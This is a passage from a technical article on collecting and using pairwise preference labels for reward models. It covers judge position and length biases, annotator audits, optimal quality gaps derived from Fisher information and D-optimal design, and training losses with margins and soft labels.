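Random guessing would also produce conflicting verdicts on half of all pairs, but it would favour the two positions equally, which DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't do. When the article came before the summaries, it picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it favoured the second position by 26% to 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Other tests have found a preference for whichever response comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model judges, reports this preference for every criterion and language in its analysis. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. A developer therefore can't assume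 that one correction for position will work for every judge and prompt.

Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which a judge changed its verdict were barely more similar than those on which it was consistent, with an average embedding similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. This is only weak evidence against the idea that position decides close cases, because embedding similarity measures differences in content, not quality. The pairs were also all fairly similar, which makes any effect of the gap harder to detect. They suggest that the judges fell back on position because the quality differences were hard to see, but they had no human labels to test this.

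They also tried letting the judges call two summaries equal. Allowing ties alone made the verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. When the judges also compared the summaries on separate criteria and wrote an analysis first, conflicts fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without ties or an analysis. Much of the improvement came from judges declining to choose. They called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A reward model would therefore get fewer labels that reflect only position, but also far fewer that name a winner.

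### Three causes of disagreement

When judges split 60–40 over two responses, they may be unable to see the difference reliably, they may see it clearly but want different things, or something unrelated to quality, such as length, may be swaying them. The split looks the same in each case, but collecting more labels helps only in the first.

In the running example, B is better than A by 0.5 logits, so a single label favours B 62% of the time. If 25 people judge the pair and their errors are independent, the majority will favour B about 90% of the time.

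Now suppose A is longer, and every judge gives the longer response a bonus of 1 logit. A then appears better by 0.5 logits. A single label favours B only 38% of the time, and the majority of 25 labels favours B only about 10% of the time, so repeating the comparison makes the wrong answer more likely. The same bias would affect the comparison between C and D much less, because they are 3 logits apart. Even if C were longer, judges would still prefer D 88% of the time instead of 95%.

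Length can have a large effect. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Afterwards, the longer summary won 57%. Bias may not explain the whole drop, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

People favour longer responses too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, reports a length bias of 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for model judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while one small Qwen model favoured them slightly less. Adding human labels therefore won't necessarily remove a length bias, and switching to a different model judge might reduce or increase it.

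Disagreement over what makes a response good needs different treatment. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks with one correct answer, such as counting the words in a document, from tasks that depend on people's beliefs and experiences, such as identifying sexist language. When judges disagree about a word count, someone has made a mistake that should be fixed, but when they disagree about sexist language, the cause can be a difference in their views. A majority vote discards that information, and collecting more labels won't make the judges agree.

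Stricter instructions can make annotators agree without making their labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that defined television violence so exactly that its coders agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show, which few viewers would have done.

The same person may prefer different responses depending on the question asked. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked people to rank replies to personal problems both by what the advice seeker would want now and by what would help in the longer term. The raters thought one specially trained model's replies would help more in the longer term than the original model's, but they were almost evenly divided over which the advice seeker would want now. If a developer asks only which response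 is "better", some annotators may answer one of these questions and some the other.

A few checks can help separate the causes. If one person keeps changing their mind about a pair, they probably can't see the difference reliably. If each person gives the same answer every time but people disagree with each other, they probably want different things. Swapping the order of the responses or equalizing their lengths can reveal a bias that everyone shares.

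Researchers can also show judges the opposing reasoning and see whether they change their minds. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases where the experts and the model had disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant, along with the model's reasoning when available. Experts who knew the general area accepted the model's answer more often than experts who had written the question. The question writers were more inclined to call the difference subjective. The same kind of disagreement may therefore come from missing knowledge in one group and from differing standards in another.

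### Telling careful annotators from careless ones

Close pairs also make it hard to check whether annotators are doing their job. If people would split 50–50 on a pair, a careful annotator's answer is as unpredictable as a coin flip. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how much this affects audits.

In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise guesses. A careful annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, and an expert checking the work prefers it with probability $p_e$. The two agree with probability

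$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$$

When either $p$ or $p_e$ is one half, the second term disappears and the agreement rate reveals nothing about $\eta$.

For example, we might want to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses half the time. If the expert follows the same Bradley-Terry curve as a careful annotator, the agreement rates are as follows. The last column gives the approximate number of checks at which there is a 5% chance of accusing the careful annotator and a 5% chance of clearing the careless one.

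| Quality gap (logits) | Careful annotator agrees with expert | Half-guessing annotator agrees with expert | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 51% | 12,000 |
| 1.1 | 63% | 56% | 670 |
| 2 | 79% | 65% | 100 |
| 3 | 91% | 70% | 36 |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 14 |

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated preference rates for four real datasets. On three of them, where many pairs had no clear winner, an auditor needed about 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. On Skywork, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the auditor knows the true preference rate for every pair. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to recheck several hundred of them, and Liu and colleagues note that the company could then pay the expert to do the labelling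 instead.

As an alternative, they propose giving each annotator some pairs twice and checking whether the two labels match. An annotator who guesses will match their own earlier label half the time. A careful annotator should match it much more often, even on pairs where people disagree, as long as the annotator's own preferences are stable.

That assumption may not hold for close pairs. In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time overall, and 59% of the time when they had first called one response "slightly better". An annotator who judged 36% of pairs with perfect consistency and guessed on the rest would also repeat 68% of their choices. Repeating pairs with a clear winner would therefore be a better way to find careless annotators.

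An audit made up entirely of very wide pairs can miss annotators who only skim the responses. A skimmer might always notice a useless answer but miss a subtle factual error, and so pass an audit at 5 logits while guessing on much of the real work. Liu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that an annotator is equally likely to be careful on every pair. An audit using gaps of 2 or 3 logits needs more checks but is more likely to detect skimming.

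## How much a comparison teaches at each gap

Pairs of responses that are very far apart are useful for catching careless annotators, but their labels are so predictable that they barely change what we know about the gap between the responses.

Fisher information measures how much a comparison's label reveals about an unknown quantity. If each label carries information $I$, the best estimate from $n$ independent labels has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, so doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed for the same precision.

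### One pair with an unknown gap

Let $d$ be the quality gap and $p=\sigma(d)$ the probability that a judge prefers the better response. The logistic curve has the convenient property that its slope at any point is $p(1-p)$. The log-probability of the label is $\log p$ if the better response wins and $\log(1-p)$ if it loses, so its derivative with respect to $d$ is $1-p$ after a win and $-p$ after a loss. Fisher information is the average square of this derivative:

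$$I(d) = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This value is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.25. The table lists it for the six pairs in the running example, plus a tie and a 4-logit pair.

| Pair | Gap (logits) | Information per label | Labels worth one label on a tie | Labels for a standard error of 0.25 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 0 | 0.250 | 1 | 64 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.235 | 1.1 | 68 |
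| B and C | 1.5 | 0.149 | 1.7 | 107 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.105 | 2.4 | 152 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 354 |
| A 4-logit pair | 4 | 0.018 | 14 | 906 |
| B and D | 4.5 | 0.011 | 23 | 1,470 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.007 | 38 | 2,410 |

We learn 35 times as much about the gap from each label on A and B as from a label on A and D, even though more than a third of the labels on A and B favour the worse response. The 35-fold figure already accounts for that noise. Widening a gap from 0 to 0.5 logits changes the preference rate by 12 percentage points, which a modest number of labels can detect. Widening it from 5 to 5.5 changes the rate by about a quarter of a point.

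The standard errors are large-sample approximations that are too small for wide pairs with few labels. If 100 judges compare A and D, there is a 51% chance that all of them prefer D. Those labels would fit a gap of 5 logits or 50, so the estimate would have no upper limit.

Lapses make wide pairs even less informative. With a 4% lapse rate, a label on a tie loses 8% of its information, but a label on A and D loses 76%. It then takes about 146 labels on A and D to match one on a tie, compared with 38 without lapses.

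All this concerns the size of the gap. One label is nearly always enough just to tell whether D is better than A.

### A known difference with an unknown weight

A reward model estimates how much some property of a response matters, then applies that estimate to other responses. It rarely has to estimate the gap in an isolated pair.

Suppose that each factual error lowers a response's quality by $w$ logits, and we want to estimate $w$. We can count the errors, so we know that one response has $x$ more errors than the other. The gap is $d=wx$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is $x$ times what it was before, so the information about $w$ is

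$$I(w) = x^2\,p(1-p)$$

If two responses have the same number of errors, we learn nothing from the label about how much an error lowers the reward. We also learn almost nothing when the difference in errors is very large, because the response with fewer errors will win whether each error lowers the reward by 1 logit or 2.

To find the best difference, substitute $x=d/w$ and maximize $d^2p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

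$$d\,(2p-1) = 2$$

The solution is $d=2.40$ logits, a preference rate of 92%. As a check, $d^2p(1-p)$ is 0.4381 at 2.3 logits, 0.4392 at 2.4 and 0.4381 at 2.5. If an error really costs 0.8 logits, the numbers look like this:

| Extra errors in the worse response | Gap (logits) | Preference rate | Information about $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 83% | 0.56 |
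| 3 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 98% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 99% | 0.29 |

The peak is fairly flat. Any gap between about 1.6 and 3.5 logits gives at least 80% of the maximum.

The same formula gives the percentage error in a single gap. An error of 0.25 logits is half of the 0.5-logit gap between A and B but a twentieth of the 5-logit gap between A and D. Estimating a 2.4-logit gap to within 10% would take about 230 labels, compared with about 1,700 for a 0.5-logit gap and 600 for a 5-logit gap.

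### Estimating two things at once

Judges may also favour whichever response they see first. If this adds $a$ logits to the first response, the probability that they choose it is $\sigma(a+wx)$, where $x$ is now how many more errors the second response has than the first. We have to estimate both $a$, which shifts the curve sideways, and $w$, which sets its steepness. Psychologists face the same task when they estimate the position and slope of a psychometric function.

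Labels at one value of $x$ can't separate the two. Suppose instead that we choose two values of $x$, so that half the labels have a total advantage $a+wx$ of $+\delta$ logits and half of $-\delta$. The information about $a$ and $w$ together is a two-by-two matrix, and a common summary of it is its determinant, which is large when the joint uncertainty is small. A design that maximizes the determinant is called D-optimal. Per label, the determinant here is

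$$\frac{\delta^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{w^2}$$

where $p=\sigma(\delta)$. Maximizing it means maximizing $\delta\,p(1-p)$, and the derivative is zero when

$$\delta\,(2p-1) = 1$$

This gives $\delta=1.54$ logits, so the first response should win 82% of the time in one half of the pairs and 18% in the other. The value of $\delta\,p(1-p)$ is 0.2239 at 1.54 logits, compared with 0.2222 at 1.4 and 0.2220 at 1.7.

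The trials at ±1.54 logits are the best symmetric pair, and a theorem quoted by Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* lets us check them against every alternative. A design is D-optimal if, for every possible trial, the information in that trial multiplied by the design's remaining uncertainty about it is no more than the number of unknowns, which is 2 here. The product is exactly 2 at ±1.54 logits, 1.72 at a tie, 1.92 at 1 logit and 1.49 at 3 logits, so no other trial would improve the design.

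| What we want to learn | Quantity to maximize | Best gap (logits) | Preference rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap in one pair | $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 50% |
| The position and slope of a curve | $d\,p(1-p)$ | ±1.54 | 82% and 18% |
| The weight on a known difference | $d^2p(1-p)$ | 2.40 | 92% |

Experimenters who test hearing and vision worked out similar rules decades ago. Green called the stimulus level that gives the least variance a "sweetpoint", according to *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing tests. Lisi's *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope* applies Green's approach to a normal curve. Trials at the middle of the curve are best for locating the middle, while the slope has two sweetpoints, one on each side. Minimizing Lisi's formula numerically puts them 1.58 standard deviations from the middle, where the response rates are 94% and 6%. The logistic curve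 gives 92% and 8%, so the choice of curve matters little here.

Lisi also shows that smaller gaps become best for estimating the slope as lapses become more common. On the logistic curve, the best gap for estimating a weight falls from 2.4 logits with no lapses to about 2.1 at a 4% lapse rate and just under 2 at 10%. To estimate the lapse rate, Lisi suggests adding some trials with very large differences, so it could be worth labelling a few pairs like A and D to learn how often judges lapse.

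In practice nobody knows the lapse rate in advance. Xu, Hülsmeier and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures*, simulated people taking hearing tests on a smartphone, some of whom answered at random on 10% or 20% of trials. Several procedures that choose each sound by fitting a curve to all the earlier answers were prone to error. One careless answer can affect every later choice such a procedure makes. One method they tested estimates the lapse rate during the test and allows for it when choosing the next sound.

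### Responses with many features

The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features, which the earlier layers have extracted from the text. If $x_i$ is the list of feature differences for pair $i$, Shen and colleagues give the information about all the weights as

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

The square matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ contains the product of every pair of feature differences and replaces the $x^2$ in the formula for a single weight. The formula treats the features as fixed, although they change when training updates the earlier layers.

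With one feature, responses that differ a lot must also have a large quality gap. With two, the differences can cancel. Suppose that accuracy and clarity are each worth 1 logit per point, and compare three pairs:

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in clarity | Gap (logits) | Largest information in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different strengths | +3 | −3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Nearly identical | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
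| Better at everything | +3 | +3 | 6 | 0.04 |

The pair with different strengths carries about 100 times as much information as the pair in which one response is better at everything, and 225 times as much as the nearly identical pair. Each label on it is direct evidence of whether a point of accuracy is worth more than a point of clarity. If the true weights were 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 and 1, judges would prefer the more accurate response 77% of the time instead of 50%. For the nearly identical pair, the same change would move the rate by only 2 percentage points.

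*Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) gives a similar result for products whose attributes each have two levels. If people like every option equally, the best pairs for estimating each attribute's separate effect differ in every attribute shown.

The advice changes if attributes affect each other's value, for example if citations matter more in a long answer than in a short one. To estimate these effects between two attributes, the best pairs differ in only about half of the attributes. If one response is long with citations and the other is short without, length and citations go together in both, so comparing them can't show whether that combination adds value.

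Close pairs have another limitation, however different the two responses are. In the example, doubling the weights on both accuracy and clarity leaves the gap in the first pair at zero. The same is true of any collection of exact ties. If $w$ is the full list of weights, the information about their overall scale is proportional to

$$w^\top\mathcal{I}\,w = \sum_i d_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the gap in pair $i$. When every gap is zero, so is this sum. Ties can show that accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, but they can't show whether a point of either is worth 0.1 logits or 10. A ranking doesn't need the scale, but predicted preference rates do. Each term in the sum peaks at 2.4 logits, as it did with a single feature.

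### How many features change the best gap

Kanninen (2002) solved a version of this problem for market research in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*. In her D-optimal designs, one attribute controls how often people choose each option, and the others vary as in a conventional experiment. Price is a natural choice for the controlling attribute because a researcher can usually set it to any value.

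We can derive the best preference rate for two options with $k$ attributes. Set $k-1$ of the attributes as far apart as possible, in balanced combinations, and adjust the last so that the gap is $+d$ in half the pairs and $-d$ in the other half. Apart from constants, the determinant of the information matrix is

$$d^2\,[p(1-p)]^k$$

Each attribute contributes a factor of $p(1-p)$, which favours close pairs, but the factor of $d^2$ for the overall scale appears only once. Setting the derivative to zero gives

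$$d\,(2p-1) = \frac{2}{k}$$

| Attributes | Best gap (logits) | Preference rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92% and 8% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% and 18% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77% and 23% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% and 26% |
| 6 | 0.84 | 70% and 30% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67% and 33% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 55% and 45% |

The first two rows match the earlier results for one weight and for a position and slope. As the number of attributes grows, the best gap shrinks towards $2/\sqrt{k}$.

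For a reward model with 4,000 features in its last layer, that gap would be only 0.03 logits. I wouldn't take this as practical advice. The calculation assumes we can vary every feature freely and already know the weights well enough to balance each pair. It also gives the overall scale no more importance than any of the other 3,999 directions. A developer who uses the scores in reinforcement learning has good reason to care much more about the scale, and therefore to want wider gaps.

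### What market researchers found

Market researchers argued about close pairs long before anyone trained a reward model. They ask people to choose between two hypothetical products, and use the choices to estimate how much each attribute is worth. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, pointed out that researchers traditionally designed these surveys as if no attribute had any value. With reasonable guesses about the values, researchers could pair options with closer overall appeal, or "utility", and get more precise estimates from the same number of choices.

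*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) includes an example in which the conventional design had no balanced pairs. Changing the attribute levels to balance 11 of the 15 pairs improved efficiency by 33%.

Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, cite Kanninen's work to argue that perfect balance is not best. They put the best split for two options at around 70–30, depending on the number of attributes. Rose (2012), in *Workshop on experimental designs*, recommends splits between 65–35 and 75–25 and warns that a fully balanced design is very inefficient. Rose's range fits the formula above for surveys with about four to ten attributes.

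These findings can be reconciled. Huber and Zwerina started with pairs that were too lopsided, so moving towards balance helped, but they left 4 of their 15 pairs unbalanced. Their result supports narrowing the gap in very lopsided pairs, but not making every pair a tie.

The case for balance also assumes that people are asked to choose between two products. If they instead rate how much they prefer one, and their ratings are equally noisy for close and wide pairs, the factor of $p(1-p)$ disappears and close pairs are no more informative. Hauser and Toubia show that perfect balance leaves the scale undetermined with ratings too. In their simulations, a popular survey program that looked for balanced pairs was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed conventional design. The statistical argument for close pairs is therefore weaker if annotators can reliably rate how much better one response is.

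### Whether close choices make people less consistent

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the error in people's judgements doesn't depend on how close the two options are. Some market researchers expected people to think harder about difficult choices and so make fewer mistakes on them. Others suspected that people would answer less reliably when the options were close.

Hauser and Toubia used data from a survey about laptop bags to compare the error in two groups' answers. One group of 80 people rated pairs that a program had chosen to be close, and the other group of 88 rated a fixed set of pairs. The estimated error was 16% larger in the group with close pairs. This is one survey, with ratings instead of choices and different people in each group, so the size of the effect may not carry over to annotators comparing chatbot responses.

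Even a modest increase in random error on ties could remove most of the advantage that very close pairs have over moderately close ones. If judgements of a tie had 16% more random error than other judgements, the information from a tie would be divided by $1.16^2$, a drop of about 26%. A tie would then be only as informative as an ordinary comparison at 1.1 logits, the discrimination threshold.

Hauser and Toubia also prove that when people choose between two options, the options should be more closely matched the more accurately people answer. This fits the Bradley-Terry model with annotator ability, in which specialists with twice the ability of crowd workers need pairs with half the underlying difference to keep the preference rate at 75%.

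### The best pairs depend on the answer

A researcher can't aim for a 75% preference rate without some idea of what people prefer. In an example from Rose, one survey design was optimal for exact guesses about two attribute weights, and another was optimal on average over a range of plausible weights. When the guesses were right, the second design needed about 20% more respondents for the same precision. When the true weights were 0.3 and 0.6 instead of the guessed 0.2 and 1.1, the first design needed 72% more respondents than the second.

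In *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, Ferrini and Scarpa (2005) compared four kinds of design in simulations. Designs tuned to good prior guesses did well. But when prior information was poor and the researchers' model of people's choices was wrong, a conventional design gave less biased estimates than the tuned designs.

Choosing the pairs that look closest also introduces a systematic error. Some pairs look close because the current estimates are wrong, so the true gaps tend to be larger than predicted. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. In surveys that used ratings, the effect inflated estimates of what attributes were worth, by around 12% to 18% in simulations. They found no significant bias of this kind in an adaptive method that asked people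 to choose.

### Four responses with separate scores

Kahle and colleagues study a simpler case, in which each item has its own score and no features connect the items. The best design still depends on the unknown scores. If all the items are equally good, it gives every pair the same number of labels. If the scores are evenly spaced and far enough apart, the D-optimal design compares only neighbours. By the paper's inequalities, this starts at a spacing of about 1.06 logits, where the better of two neighbours wins 74% of the time.

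The responses in the running example aren't evenly spaced, but we can calculate the D-optimal share of labels for each pair numerically:

| Pair | Gap (logits) | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 30% |
| B and C | 1.5 | 28% |
| A and C | 2 | 8% |
| C and D | 3 | 33% |
| B and D | 4.5 | 0% |
| A and D | 5 | 0% |

The pair with the most labels is C and D, which are 3 logits apart. No other response is closer to D, so a rule that selected only near-ties would never compare D with anything and could not estimate how good it is. Splitting the labels equally among the six pairs would require 37% more labels to reach the same joint precision.

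### When rewards cover a wide range

The information in a label falls quickly as the gap grows. At a gap of $R$ logits, its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} = e^{R} + 2 + e^{-R}$$

This expression is about 150 at a gap of 5 logits, 22,000 at 10 and 485 million at 20. Many mathematical guarantees for preference learning contain it or a power of it. The proofs assume only that the true gaps are no larger than some limit $R$, so they have to cover datasets in which every label is as uninformative as one at the limit. The number of labels required therefore grows exponentially with $R$.

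These are upper limits, so a real dataset may need far fewer labels. If most of its pairs are 1 or 2 logits apart, a few very wide ones don't make the other labels less informative. But the number of labels needed to measure a gap by comparing the two responses directly does grow exponentially as the gap widens.

Measuring a large gap through an intermediate response can take fewer labels than measuring it directly. To measure the gap between A and D, we can measure the gaps from A to C and from C to D, then add them. With the labels divided optimally between the two comparisons, this takes about 970 labels for a standard error of 0.25 logits, compared with 2,410 for comparing A and D directly. Going through B as well would take about 1,400 labels, because the step from A to B is so small that it adds uncertainty without making the remaining gap much easier to measure.

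In general, if we split a range of $R$ logits into equal steps of size $s$ and divide the labels equally between them, the number of labels for a fixed precision is proportional to

$$\frac{R^2}{s^2\,p(1-p)}$$

where $p=\sigma(s)$. The best step maximizes $s^2p(1-p)$, so it is again 2.4 logits. The table uses steps of 2.5, which divide the ranges evenly, and a standard error of half a logit.

| Range (logits) | Labels for a direct comparison | Labels with steps of 2.5 logits |
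|---|---|---|
| 5 | 602 | 228 |
| 10 | 88,000 | 913 |
| 20 | 1.9 billion | 3,650 |

Doubling the range now quadruples the number of labels needed. But adding gaps together relies on the Bradley-Terry model holding across the whole chain. If some responses are more ambiguous than others, as with Thurstone's handwriting samples, each step can add its own systematic error, which more labels won't remove.

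Mingyu Chen and colleagues (2025) use a related idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They study a language model that keeps producing new responses for comparison while it learns. In earlier guarantees for this setting, the number of labels needed grew exponentially with the reward range. This is a particular problem for questions with one correct answer, where preferences can be extremely lopsided. Their method repeatedly replaces the model that supplies the responses to compare against with a better one, so that strong new responses don't keep being compared with much weaker ones. The number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the range. Their guarantee is for finding a language model that produces nearly the best responses, which doesn't require accurately estimating how much worse the bad ones are.

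## What the training loss does with close and wide pairs

Fisher information measures how much an ideal estimator could learn from a label. In practice, developers train a reward model on small batches of labelled pairs and adjust its parameters after each batch. How much the model learns from a pair therefore also depends on the size of the adjustment, which the loss determines from the model's current scores.

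### The size of one update

Let $d=r_w-r_l$ be the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))$.

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the update is proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(d))\;\nabla_\theta(r_w-r_l)$$

The second factor is the change in parameters that raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The first factor is the weight on that change. It equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, meaning the response that the label says is worse. (The second factor affects the size of the update too. Xie and colleagues show that at equal weight, responses with very different content tend to produce larger updates.)

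| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability the model gave to this label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.99 |

The formula uses the model's scores, not the true quality gap. Suppose that early in training the model scores A 2 points above D, although D is 5 logits better. A correct label then has a weight of 0.88. Once the model scores D 5 points above A, another correct label has a weight of 0.007, about 130 times smaller. The model can therefore learn a lot from wide pairs at first, but soon has almost nothing left to learn from them.

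### Wrong labels on wide pairs

Suppose the model scores D 5 points above A, and an annotator clicks A by mistake. The response labeled as the winner is 5 points behind, so the update has a weight of 0.99, and the mistaken label sends it in the wrong direction. It takes about 148 correct labels at that predicted gap to cancel one such mistake.

When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry curve, these large updates are useful. If judges prefer D at rate $p$, and $d$ is now D's score minus A's, the average push on the gap is

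$$p\,(1-\sigma(d)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = p-\sigma(d)$$

The average update is zero when the predicted preference rate equals the real one. In 1,000 labels comparing A and D, 993 small updates that widen the predicted gap balance 7 large ones that narrow it. Without those 7, the gap would keep growing past 5 logits.

Lapses, or careless labels, shrink the predicted gap much more for wide pairs than for close ones. For the wide pair, a 4% lapse rate raises the number of labels favouring A from 7 to 26 in 1,000, so the pushes balance at a gap of 3.6 logits instead of 5. The gap between A and B falls only from 0.5 to 0.48 logits.

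This assumes that the dataset has many labels on similar pairs and that these labels don't all favour the same side. A large network can also memorize individual labels. If the only label on A and B favours B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, just as it does for A and D. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) points out that even for a slight preference, a binary label sets a target probability of 1, which the model can reach only with an infinite difference in scores.

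### Margins from annotators' grades

If annotators also grade how much better the preferred response is, developers can put the grade into the loss. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models that it released in 2023. According to Kim and colleagues, annotators' ratings translated into a four-point scale, and each grade had a fixed margin $m$. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, write the loss as

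$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$$

With a margin $m$, a pair's weight becomes $1-\sigma(d-m)$. If the margin is 3, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap. Chittepu and colleagues say the margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart.

A margin also changes what the scores mean. If every pair has a margin of 1 and judges prefer one response 75% of the time, the loss is lowest at a predicted gap of 1.8 logits, compared with 1.1 without a margin. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert a gap of 1.8 to a preference rate of 86%.

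Another option is to multiply the loss by the grade, which gives $-m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version that rates responses as good, normal or bad. The multiplier is 1 for two responses at the same level, 3 for adjacent levels and 10 for a good response against a bad one. Multiplying by 10 has the same effect as including each good-against-bad pair ten times in the dataset.

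A margin can't raise any pair's weight above 1, which limits the effect of a labeling mistake. With a multiplier of 10, an annotator who wrongly marks A as far better than D could produce an update with a weight of 9.9.

Xie and colleagues compared both methods with the plain loss and with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability by the same amount for every pair. They trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The results below are average accuracies on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response in each pair higher.

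| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Margin subtracted inside the loss | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| Margin as a multiplier | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Label smoothing | 70.0% | 74.4% |

Neither use of margins helped consistently. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to noise in the margins themselves.

### Soft labels

Kim and colleagues change the target instead. If a judge rates the two responses and the ratings differ by $m$, their target probability is $t=\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly a difference in ratings turns into certainty. The loss is

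$$-t\,\log\sigma(d)-(1-t)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $d$ is $\sigma(d)-t$, which is zero at $d=\gamma m$. A pair that has reached its target gap stops affecting the parameters, and one that has overshot gets an update that narrows the gap. In one illustration, a rating difference of 9 points gives a target $t$ of 0.95, and a difference of 3 gives 0.7.

Setting the target from the rating gap limits the damage from mistakes on close pairs. If a judge rates the worse response slightly higher, the target for that response is only a little above 0.5, so the model learns a small false preference instead of one that can grow without limit.

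Soft labels can also shrink real differences if developers apply them to votes that are already noisy. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5 logits, so B wins 62% of the votes from many judges. If the winner of each vote gets a target of 0.62 to match that gap, B's average target is $0.62^2+0.38^2$, or 53%, which implies a gap of only 0.12 logits. Soft labels work best when the rating difference is a better guide to quality than a single vote.

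Kim and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. Compared with the plain loss, soft labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 63.6% to 65.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and had GPT-4 grade the chosen answers out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of conversation questions. With 256 candidates per question, the smaller soft-label model's choices scored 5.28, against 5.16 for the plain model's. With 16 candidates, the soft-label model's choices scored lower, at 5.07 against 5.15. The soft-label model did better only when choosing among many candidates, where a reward model's overestimates do the most harm.

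A 7-billion-parameter model trained using DPO with soft labels scored 7.53 on MT-bench, compared with 7.40 for ordinary DPO and 7.12 for DPO with label smoothing. The gain was much larger on a second dataset, which used the votes of Reddit users, where the score rose from 6.49 to 7.23. Reddit votes are probably a noisier guide to quality than the GPT-4 ratings in the first dataset, so soft labels had more damage to prevent.

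### Asking which preference is stronger

Margins and soft labels both need a number for the difference in quality, and people use rating scales inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues instead show an annotator two comparisons and ask which one has the clearer winner. If the answer is that A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the gap between A and B should be at least as large as the gap between C and D. The predicted gap in the weaker comparison can then serve as the margin for the stronger one:

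$$-\log\sigma\big(d_{\text{strong}}-\text{sg}[d_{\text{weak}}]\big)$$

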